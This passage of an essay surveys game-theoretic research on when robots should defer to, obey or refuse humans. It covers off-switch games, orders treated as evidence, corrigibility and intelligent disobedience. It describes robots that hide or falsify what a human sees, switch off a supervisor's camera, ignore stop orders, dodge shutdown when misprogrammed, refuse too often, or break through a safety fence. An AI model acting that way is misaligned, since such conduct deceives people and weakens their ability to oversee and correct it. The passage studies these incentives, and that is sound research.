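The researchers next let each party send one free message before the robot moves. If the woman can report her version, the robot knows both facts, so it has no reason to ask and runs the code only when it will work, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If the robot can report the code type instead, she knows both facts, and a robot that always asks also gets the pair 2.

In every game of this kind, if the human has enough messages to report anything she might see, some optimal pair of policies has a robot that never asks. Her report tells the robot everything she has seen, so it can decide alone. If the robot can report everything it sees, some optimal pair has a robot that always asks. If both can report everything, the human and robot do equally well whoever decides, so a designer who wants the human to have the final say can give it to her without making the outcome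 worse.

With a limited number of messages, deference can rise and fall. One of the paper's examples has three situations that only the robot can distinguish. Two are rare and high-stakes, and the third is common and low-stakes. In the table, each rare situation has a probability of 5 per cent.

| Messages the robot can choose from | How often the robot asks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One, so it can convey nothing | Always | 7.50 |
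| Two | 10 per cent of the time | 9.75 |
| Three | Always | 10.25 |

When the robot has two messages, it uses them to report which of the two rare, high-stakes situations it has seen. It handles the common situation without asking, and its silence serves as a third message. The rarer the high-stakes situations are, the closer the robot comes to never asking.

Restricting what the human can say may not produce more deference either. In another example, the robot asks the human in 40 per cent of cases when she can send one of two messages. When she can send none, it asks in 20 per cent of cases and the average payoff falls from 1.3 to 1.

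### If what she has to report is a preference

If a woman can tell the robot that she runs version 1.0, it needn't ask her whether to run the code. Formally, the same is true if she can tell it what she wants. Her preferences count as part of what she observes, so the theorem covers a report of θ as well as a report of the version. But the theorem's condition is much harder to meet for a preference.

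The house-building game described earlier has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, but about 1,330 bits are enough to name one of them, and a short paragraph of text carries more than that. The difficulty is that the human has to know the whole plan and share with the robot a code that maps each message to one plan. A version number already comes with such a code, but a request like "I'd like it airy, but not cold" does not.

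The theorem also gives her one message for each θ that the robot considers possible, so a wish missing from the robot's list has no message. The supervisor who minds robots only on visiting days would have to choose between "I mind" and "I don't mind", and either would mislead the robot. Facts can be missing from the list too, but the robot may discover them as it works. If it has considered only versions 1.0 and 2.0 and the computer runs 3.0, it will find out when a command first fails.

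She may also not have decided what she wants, like the man who answered "money". The robot would treat his answer as complete and could stop asking him permanently, whereas after a complete report about the floor it would stop asking only until the floor changed.

So even after a person tells a robot what she wants, the robot still has reason to defer to her about anything she left out, provided it allows for the possibility that her report was incomplete.

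### A human who learns nothing from being asked

Many people would answer the robot's question based on what they can see themselves, without wondering why it asked. The researchers also study a human like this, who approves the action whenever her own evidence favours it. They cite experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand seldom reason more than a step or two about each other.

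The surprising results above hold whether or not the human infers anything from the robot's question. In the original File Deletion Game, the version example and the bug example, she gives the same answers either way, so the robot's best policy is also the same.

But giving such a human more information can make the pair worse off. Suppose she sees one of three things, the robot sees one of two, and all six combinations are equally likely.

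| | Robot sees A | Robot sees B |
|---|---|---|
| She sees 1 | +1 | +1 |
| She sees 2 | +2 | −3 |
| She sees 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell all three apart, she says yes only when she sees 1. The robot then always asks, and the average payoff is 2/6. If she can tell only whether it is 3, she says yes to both 1 and 2, because together they are worth 1/4 on average. The robot then asks when it sees A and drops the task when it sees B, and the average payoff is 3/6. A robot that shares her goals would prefer her to see less. But a human who took the question as a sign that the robot had seen A would lose nothing by seeing more.

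### A warehouse with two secrets

Whether the human reads the robot's signals makes no difference in the File Deletion Game, but it determines whether an accident happens in Tong's oversight game. Tong's paper is a theoretical preprint with no experiments, and the numbers in its example are illustrative.

A robot arm in a warehouse proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. Only she knows how she weighs speed against safety. With the factored payoff described earlier, the grasp is worth 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = +430 if the rack is sound. If the bracket is failing, the stack topples with probability 0.70, for a payoff of −1,000, and the item drops with probability 0.20, for a payoff of −700, so the grasp is worth −840.

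The operator thinks the bracket has a 0.30 probability of failing. She therefore estimates the payoff of the grasp as 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49, and prefers it to stopping the robot, which pays 0. The robot can either act or ask her first, and asking lowers the payoff by 100. She decides whether she would step in without knowing whether the robot has asked, and she doesn't treat a question as evidence of danger. If the robot asks, she will trust it and let the grasp go ahead, so the payoff if the bracket fails is −940 instead of −840. The robot therefore doesn't ask, and the stack probably falls.

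The operator would step in only if she thought the probability of a failing bracket was above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. An operator who put it at 0.35 would estimate the grasp's value at −14.5 and stop it when asked, so the robot would ask and the loss would be 100. A slightly more pessimistic operator therefore gets a far better result without knowing any more about the bracket.

Asking prevents the accident if it is a credible signal, meaning that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard and the operator knows this. A question then makes her certain that the grasp is worth −840, so she stops it. The robot is unsure whether she minds accidents this much or would find even the risky grasp worthwhile, and gives each a probability of one half. Compared with never asking, this policy gains 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per round on average. It is worthwhile whenever the probability that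 she minds accidents this much is above 100/840, or about 0.12. Her initial estimate of the hazard no longer affects whether the robot should ask, because the question makes her certain that the hazard is there.

If the operator minds accidents and stops every grasp the robot asks about, the robot needs to be selective about when it asks. If it asks about every rack with a failing bracket and no sound ones, the pair averages 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 100 = 271. Each question about a sound rack loses the 430 as well as the 100. If the robot asks about more than 60 per cent of sound racks, the pair averages less than the 49 it would get if the robot never asked.

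Part of the failure comes from the interface. Tong's robot can act or ask, but unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it can't drop the task on its own. With that option, a robot that had seen the bracket would drop the grasp for a payoff of 0, unless it thought the other kind of operator would value the dangerous grasp at more than 840. The example therefore applies best where the robot has a real reason to think the operator may want the risky action.

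Over repeated rounds, even the operator who ignores questions can learn. When the bracket is failing, each grasp has a 90 per cent chance of causing an accident that never happens with a sound rack, so she usually learns from one accident. The robot can prevent some accidents by asking even when it expects her to trust it. If she takes account of the question from the next round on, she stops every later grasp. Tong shows that this is better than never asking if the probability that she minds is above 0.12 divided by the discount factor, which is about 0.13 if each round counts 90 per cent as much as the last. Tong doesn't compare other policies and doesn't know which is best over many rounds.

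### Hiding facts to learn a preference

A robot may also control what the human sees. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with her observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but leave her better informed. They ask when a robot that shares her goals would interfere.

One reason for a robot to hide information from a human is to convey what it knows. Suppose a woman wants to install a software package and sees a list of the available versions. The robot knows which versions will work with her other software but can't send her a message, so it hides the ones that won't, and she picks any version left on the list. If she knows the robot's policy, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one. If the robot can tell her which versions work, it no longer has to hide any.

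The robot may also falsify what the human sees to find out what she wants. In Emmons and colleagues' example, a woman chooses between two computers in a cluster for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer uses graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about who made the ordinary ones. The robot knows neither preference, and later it will have to choose computers for her. Today both computers have ordinary processors, so if the robot displayed them accurately, her choice would reveal only her preference about the maker. If the robot makes one of them appear to have graphics processors, her choice reveals which type of processor she prefers, which matters more to her.

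The same incentive arises in the earlier corridor example if the supervisor watches through a camera that the robot can switch off. The floor is wet on 10 per cent of days. After a correction, the probability of a dislike is 0.43 with the camera on and 0.67 with it off, because she can't then have corrected the robot over a puddle she saw. The robot makes its later trips alone, without seeing the floor, and uses the short corridor only if she let it pass today.

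| What the robot does | Value of today's trip | Value of each later trip |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the camera on | 1.46 | 1.05 |
| Switches the camera off | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Leaves it on and asks first whether she minds robots | 1.50 | 1.26 |

Switching the camera off loses 0.31 today, because she can't warn the robot about a puddle, but gains 0.11 on every later trip. With three or more later trips, the robot does better with it off. The gain comes from what the robot learns about her wishes, since a correction she makes without seeing the facts can only reflect what she wants.

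The incentive disappears in the last row, where she can tell the robot what she wants without losing any payoff. The robot learns more from her answer, so it doesn't have to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues prove this for every assistance game in which both parties can send unlimited messages without reducing their payoffs. Letting only the robot send messages is not enough, because she has the information the robot lacks.

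The incentive also disappears if she is willing to use her choice as a code. For example, she could pick the left of two ordinary computers to signal that she prefers graphics machines. But she and the robot would have to agree on the code beforehand, and she would sometimes have to take the computer she likes less. Emmons and colleagues think people are unlikely to do this, and most people choosing a computer would take the one they like better.

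Emmons and colleagues think interference would remain a practical concern, because answering questions takes effort and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other. In the corridor, asking is better than switching the camera off, even for a single later trip, unless answering lowers her payoff by more than about 0.45. A sensible robot would ask one question about her lasting wish and leave the camera on.

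Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the robot's policy can allow for it. Her beliefs become less certain but are not wrong on average. Someone who doesn't know that the display may be false can't allow for this, so she wrongly believes that she is choosing a graphics machine.

### When she makes mistakes

The third reason they find for interference is that the human errs. Suppose one of two settings for a command is better, by either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives her the better setting and the size of the difference. A short summary identifies only the better setting, so she expects a difference of 4. A noisily rational human with β = 1 does slightly better with the summary, averaging 3.93 against 3.86, because she errs more often when she knows that the difference is only 1. This result assumes that people err more when less is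 at stake, so a robot would need evidence that its user errs in that way before hiding the manual.

To measure how the first and third reasons interact, Emmons and colleagues simulated a shopping game. There are five products, each with two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a product's value is the sum of the two. The human sees the first quality of every product, and the robot sees the second quality of some. The robot can hide products so that the human can't choose them. It hides those with the lowest second quality, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

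They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the robot saw none of the products' qualities, each additional product it hid made the outcome worse. The more qualities it saw, the more products it was worth hiding. When it saw two qualities and the human chose almost at random, it did best to hide four of the five products and so choose for her. With a more reliable human, hiding some products still helped, but hiding too many lost the benefit of what she knew.

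The simulated human never asks why products are missing, and the robot always hides a fixed number of them. The simulation also has no unknown preference, so only the theory and its examples support the claim that a robot has an incentive to hide facts to learn what the human wants.

### Playing the same game

Most of these results concern optimal pairs of policies, where the human and the robot know the payoffs, the probabilities and each other's policies. In the off-switch problem where both have private information, nobody knows an efficient way to decide whether any pair of policies reaches a given payoff. Finding the robot's best response to a human who ignores its signals is comparatively easy.

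The examples prove that deference can fall when information rises, but not how often it does. The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a peer-reviewed 2025 conference paper, leaves open whether such cases are common in practice. Results that don't involve reading signals, such as the 7/4 in the File Deletion Game, need the least agreement between the human and the robot. Tong's remedy needs the most, since it works only if the operator knows when the robot asks.

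Even the robot that needs no agreement has to know the payoffs. Suppose it believes that legacy code on version 2.0 loses 1, but the code actually deletes the wrong files and loses 20. If it runs legacy code without asking, the pair averages (3 − 20 + 5)/4 = −3. If it always asks, a woman who knows about the danger says no on both versions, and the average is 0. Her veto is worth most when the robot's payoffs are wrong, but the robot gives it up whenever those payoffs imply that asking would lose value. The researchers also worry that the payoff both players maximize may not capture everything she cares about.

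In this game, the robot can avoid the choice by sending the human one message with the code type and then waiting. She then runs the code only when it will work, and the pair averages 2 whether or not the robot knew about the 20.

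## Obeying orders that may be mistaken

A robot that defers, as in the off-switch game, leaves a decision to its supervisor before she has made it, and her veto is final. An order comes after she has decided, and the robot can still choose whether to follow it. If she says "take the long way", the robot can consider this and take the short corridor anyway. A robot's level of obedience is the probability that it does what she ordered. A robot can obey every order without deferring, because each time it may work out for itself that the ordered action is best.

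### Orders as evidence

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, modelled a supervisor who gives an order in every round. The robot sees the state of the world and hears the order, and can then take any action. The order doesn't change the world, so it matters only as evidence about θ. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, with θ as the weights. Milli and colleagues call the general model a supervision POMDP, after a standard model of decisions under partial information, but they mostly study a simpler version with independent rounds.

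Two quantities describe the robot in round n, where oₙ is the order and aₙ is what the robot does:

Oₙ = P(aₙ = oₙ)

Δₙ = E[R(sₙ, aₙ) − R(sₙ, oₙ)]

Oₙ is the robot's level of obedience. Δₙ is the autonomy advantage, the extra reward the pair expects from the robot's action compared with following the order. A blindly obedient robot always has an advantage of zero, so a robot can have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

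The best robot averages θ over its beliefs, given all the orders so far, and takes the action that is best for that average. It never does worse on average than a blindly obedient robot, since it can always choose to follow the order. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot is blindly obedient exactly when the human is rational. A rational human never errs, so the robot can discard every θ under which one of her orders would have been a mistake. Her latest order is then best under every θ that remains, so it is best on average. If she does err, the robot eventually knows θ well enough to recognise some of her orders as mistakes.

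Suppose the corridor floor is always dry, and the supervisor is equally likely to mind or not mind robots there. The right route is worth 4 more than the wrong one. Each day she orders the robot to take one of the routes, naming the wrong one with a fixed probability. The best robot then follows the majority of her orders so far.

| | She errs 10% of the time | She errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
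| Obedience to the first order | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Obedience to the third order | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Obedience in the long run | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Autonomy advantage on the third order | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Autonomy advantage in the long run | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The robot disobeys the third order only when it contradicts two earlier orders that agreed. With a 10 per cent error rate, this happens with probability 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.09. As the robot learns, its rate of obedience falls towards the probability that the supervisor's order is right. It can gain more from learning when the supervisor errs often, but it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence. By the third order, it has 72 per cent of the possible advantage with the careful supervisor and 28 per cent with the careless one.

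Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features in each round. They drew θ and the features from normal distributions and set the human's β to 0.5, which they write as 2 because their β is the inverse of the one used here. The robot's advantage rose to the maximum, and its obedience fell until it followed only the best orders.

### Why the simpler robot obeys first

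Keeping a full set of beliefs about θ takes a lot of computation, so many robots use a single estimate. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ that makes the orders so far most probable, ignoring any prior. Suppose a robot starts out 95 per cent sure that its supervisor doesn't mind robots in the short corridor, and she gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time. She orders it to go the long way. Bayes' rule raises the probability that she minds to only 0.32, so the best robot takes the short corridor. The maximum-likelihood robot obeys, because it only compares the chance of this order if she minds, 0.9, with the chance if she doesn't, 0.1.

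This holds generally for the first order. If some θ makes the order the best action, scaling θ up brings the order's probability close to one. The best-fitting estimate therefore ranks the order first, provided the designers allow θ to be large enough. Milli and colleagues prove that if some robot that acts on an estimate of θ follows the first order, the maximum-likelihood robot does too. They count this as a reason to use maximum likelihood, since designers may want a new robot to give its owner the benefit of the doubt.

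The maximum-likelihood robot is also less sensitive to a wrong β. Since β and the reward appear only as a product, a wrong β rescales the estimate of θ without changing the ranking of actions. The best robot is more sensitive because β determines how much weight it gives the human's orders relative to its prior. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a robot obeys too much if it overrates her reliability and too little if it underrates it.

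### Missing and surplus features

Both robots can still have the wrong list of features. Suppose a robot can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, and speed is the only feature it considers. Fast is best if she likes speed and slow is best if she dislikes it, so no weight on speed makes medium better than both. The robot therefore never drives at medium speed on purpose, however often she orders it. She may want medium speed because it gets the medicine there in time without spilling the soup, but the robot has no feature for spilling.

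In the simulations, a robot that knew only one of the ten features could judge an order to be the best action only if the ordered action ranked highest or lowest on that feature. If the human's choice were unrelated to that feature, this would be true of two orders in ten. A robot with missing features is therefore less obedient than it should be from the start, and Milli and colleagues found that it could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly.

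Hadfield-Menell compares robots that model human preferences with between one and twenty features, at three points in the game. At the start, a robot with missing features loses reward, while surplus features make no difference. After ten rounds, a robot with surplus features also loses reward, because it obeys mistaken orders that it could have corrected. After 100 rounds, the robot with surplus features has recovered, but the robot with missing features never does and keeps overruling good orders. A designer who is unsure whether people care about a feature should therefore include it.

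Milli and colleagues test for missing features by checking how readily a maximum-likelihood robot would follow first orders. For the first B rounds, the robot obeys every order. It also estimates θ from each order alone, as if it were the first, and checks whether it would have followed that order. If its features are right, it nearly always should have. If the share of orders it would have followed falls short of one by more than a small margin, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate. With B set to ten, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and just as well when none were.

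The test works because there were ten actions to choose from. With only two routes, each is best under some θ, so the robot can explain any single order. The supervisor who minds robots only on visiting days would pass the test, because it checks each order separately. Each of her orders fits either "she minds" or "she doesn't", and only the pattern over several days shows that neither is right. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* uses this proposal as an example of a safeguard that protects against some kinds of error but leaves the robot unresponsive to correction when it has another kind.

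### When the robot cannot see everything

Milli and colleagues assume the robot sees the whole state of the world, and Hadfield-Menell keeps this assumption. Once such a robot knows θ, it can only attribute an order it disagrees with to a slip by the human.

Now suppose the robot knows θ exactly but cannot see every danger, such as the hospital bed coming round the corner. A trip is worth +4 if the corridor is safe and −20 if there is a hazard, which happens on 5 per cent of trips. Stopping is worth 0. The supervisor orders the robot to stop with probability 0.95 if there is a hazard and 0.05 if there isn't. After a stop order, the probability of a hazard is

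0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.5

Continuing has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 20 = −8, so the robot should obey. A robot that is certain its view of the corridor is complete assigns the hazard zero probability, treats the order as noise and drives on. Over many trips, a robot that obeys stop orders earns 3.56 on average, compared with 2.80 for one that ignores them.

The hidden hazard also shows that full obedience doesn't require a perfectly rational supervisor. This supervisor errs one time in twenty, yet the best robot follows every order she gives, because its own evidence is never strong enough to outweigh hers. The robot already knows θ, so it isn't obeying in order to learn it. Its obedience also won't fall over time, since her informational advantage recurs each day.

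The earlier result that obedience falls as the robot learns therefore applies only to orders based on what the supervisor wants. A robot that treats all orders as evidence about θ will also become less obedient to warnings as it gets to know her better, even though this teaches it nothing about the floor.

### When the robot sees the danger

A guide dog's handler knows where she wants to go, but the dog can see the road. Trainers teach guide dogs what they call intelligent disobedience. *See Spot Guide* (2024), a study of a four-legged robot as a guide, describes this as acting on something about the environment that the handler doesn't know, such as a speeding car or a sudden drop.

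The same calculation that led the corridor robot to obey can lead a guide robot to refuse. Suppose crossing a road is worth +4 when it is safe and −20 when it is dangerous, which is 5 per cent of the time. The robot's camera raises an alarm in 95 per cent of dangerous cases and 5 per cent of safe ones. After an alarm, the probability of danger is 0.5 and crossing is worth −8. If a blind handler then says "go", the robot learns nothing new, because it already knew she wanted to cross and she can't see the road. It should stay on the kerb. If the order comes instead from someone who is watching the road and is right 95 per cent of the time, with errors independent of the camera's, the probability of danger drops back to 0.05. Crossing is then worth 2.8, and the robot should go.

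So the robot needs to know what the person giving the order could have seen, as well as how often she errs. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) sets out five steps for an assistant that may refuse an order. The assistant starts with standing goals, such as keeping its handler safe, and then works out what she wants at the moment. Next it infers how she plans to get it, checks the plan against both sets of goals, and if they conflict, proposes something else, asks, or overrides her. Inferring her plan lets the robot object early. If she asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing she can't use safely, the robot can suggest another route before they reach the crossing, while leaving the choice of destination to her.

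Not all of Mirsky's examples respect it. In one, a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. The user can see the same sentence the program is checking, and may know why the odd wording is there.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog's situation as a formal game. A leader proposes an action, and a follower either allows it or blocks it, which leaves everything unchanged. The leader can tell whether an action would reach the goal at once, but only the follower can tell whether it would be harmful. The leader gets +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm, while the follower gets +1 for blocking a harmful action and −1 for blocking a harmless one. In a single round, the follower does best by blocking harmful actions and allowing the rest.

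Longer games bring a problem that Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap. This is a set of states with no way to reach the goal, where every harmless move leads to another state in the set. The follower keeps the leader safe there but has an incentive to stay, because it gets +1 each time it blocks a harmful proposal and nothing for reaching the goal. Hornig and Mirsky argue that a leader who keeps heading for the goal will get there if a safe path exists. But their leader recognises only moves that reach the goal immediately, so it isn't clear how she would know which way to go from further away. They count it as an advantage that the follower needs no reward for reaching the goal, since designers can then leave the goal out of its programming, but this also gives the follower its incentive to stay in the trap. In an assistance game, the follower shares the leader's payoff, so a trap would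 be worth nothing to either of them. The paper has no experiments, and Hornig and Mirsky point out that it assumes an unchanging world and a follower that never misjudges an action.

### Who may override a refusal

A robot that can refuse will sometimes refuse wrongly. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that it should always give its reasons for refusing, and that those reasons should determine whether the user can insist.

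| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Damage to the machine | In an emergency |
| The order is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The robot has something more useful to do | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user has to show that she has the authority and accept liability. Slavkovik and colleagues' table lets users accept risks to themselves, yet elsewhere they say that a blind owner who tells a guide dog to go as a driver runs a red light should have no choice. The difference between what the human knows and what she wants explains both judgements. The owner doesn't know about the car, so her order isn't a decision to risk being hit. A surgeon who insists on a risky technique after the robot has objected knows the risk and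 accepts it. If there is time, a robot can explain its refusal, so that an order repeated afterwards is an informed decision to accept the risk.

The row for unethical and illegal orders is harder to defend. Slavkovik and colleagues reason that the operator can't accept a danger for nearby workers because the workers can't consent to it. But one of their examples of an unethical order is to send phishing emails to a list of people, who haven't consented either.

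### How well simulated robots refuse

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) presents a simulated test for robots that can refuse orders. A simulated person gives orders, some risky, and the robot has only a noisy estimate of the risk. It can comply, refuse in one of four styles, ask for clarification or suggest something safer. The main measure is the share of risky orders that the robot carried out and that ended in harm.

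| Robot | Risky orders ending in harm | Refusals per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 70.2% | 0 |
| Refuses above a fixed level of risk | 25.8% | 10.6 |
| Four trained robots, familiar users | 1.3–1.9% | 14.2–16.9 |
| Four trained robots, unfamiliar users and disturbances | 8.3–11.4% | 25.5–31.2 |

The trained robots did far better than blindly obedient ones, but when conditions changed they caused several times as much harm and refused orders nearly twice as often. The person's simulated trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from at least 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.58. When the standard trained robot could not ask questions or suggest alternatives, its rate of harm with familiar users rose from 1.7 to 5.0 per cent.

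Kuzmenko and Shvai based the simulated trust on ratings from 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, who read short scenarios. In one, a supervisor asks a robot to lift a crate that is too heavy for it. On a seven-point scale, robots that complied got an average trust rating of 2.84, robots that refused and voiced concern got 6.11, and robots that refused and offered an alternative got 6.20. All ten scenarios involved a clearly risky order, so nobody rated a robot that refused a sensible one. The simulation has a similar gap, because the person's orders carry no information about the risk. It therefore tests robots in the guide dog's position but not in that of the corridor robot, whose supervisor has seen the puddle.

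### Obeying without interpreting

Some researchers would prefer a robot that follows certain orders without considering why the human gave them, because the robot's interpretation depends on a model that is bound to be wrong somewhere. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), almost every standard method for inferring rewards from behaviour is guaranteed to give the right result only if it has the correct discount factor and the correct model of how actions change the world. A false belief about the world can therefore lead to a false belief about what someone wants. However, the guarantee concerns exact agreement, and small errors will presumably produce similar behaviour, according to the paper.

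Carey shows how large the loss can be when the error isn't small. In his game, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1, and θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one case in ten, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. It then takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because 2 + 52θ is greater than 1 for both values of θ. In 5 per cent of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the pair loses 50. These games contribute −2.5 to the average value, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

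Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help if the robot interprets the order, because the faulty robot calculates that shutting down is worth 0 and carrying on is worth at least 2. If the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down when told to, she can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it starts the risky one. The outcome is then worth 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

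The hazard example shows why confident errors matter most. Suppose hazards occur on 5 per cent of trips, but the robot believes the rate is different.

| Chance of a hazard, according to the robot | What it does | Average value of a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1% | Ignores stop orders | 2.80 |
| Between about 1% and 79% | Obeys every order | 3.56 |
| Above about 79% | Never goes, even when told to | 0 |

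A robot's estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten without lowering its score, unless the robot is so confident that the human's orders no longer affect what it does. A blindly obedient robot scores 3.56 in every row of the table and needs no estimate. Situational confidence offers little protection here because it seldom detects a hazard stop.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent maximising a single reward can meet all five standard conditions for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class, which includes environments with an off switch and a way for the agent to rewrite its own reward. A single reward may still work in a particular environment. The paper proposes giving the agent several separate rewards in strict order of priority. Rewards for leaving the off switch alone and avoiding catastrophe come first, and the agent considers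 its task only when choosing among options that satisfy them.

One reply is that hard-coded obedience needs a correct design too. If Carey's faulty robot can find a path that avoids the place where she could shut it down, it takes that path. Designers could reward it for shutting down, but if the reward is large enough, the working robot shuts down as well and the game produces no value. They could instead give it exactly the reward it would have earned by going on, but then it accepts shutdown only if avoiding the button involves at least a small loss.

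A robot that always obeys can also do no better than the person giving the orders. If the supervisor of the corridor robot erred 30 per cent of the time in both directions, obeying her would be worth 2.36 a trip, less than the 2.80 from ignoring her stop orders. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. They conclude that robots should err towards obedience until their models are better, and should eventually decide for themselves when to obey.

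How much this disagreement matters depends on the order. The case for obeying without interpreting is strongest for orders to stop, since a robot that stops by mistake usually just fails to make a delivery, and weakest for orders to go. A guide dog that refuses to cross a road stays still, as it would if told to stop, so the same robot could have a hard-coded stop and be trained to refuse some orders to move. The two conflict when standing still is dangerous. If a guide robot is halfway across the road when its handler hears a horn and says "stop", obeying may be the worst thing it can do. Mirsky describes a warehouse robot that breaks through its own safety fence to carry explosives away from a fire. A robot with permission to do that could save the building, but if its smoke detector gives a false alarm, it will carry explosives out among the staff.
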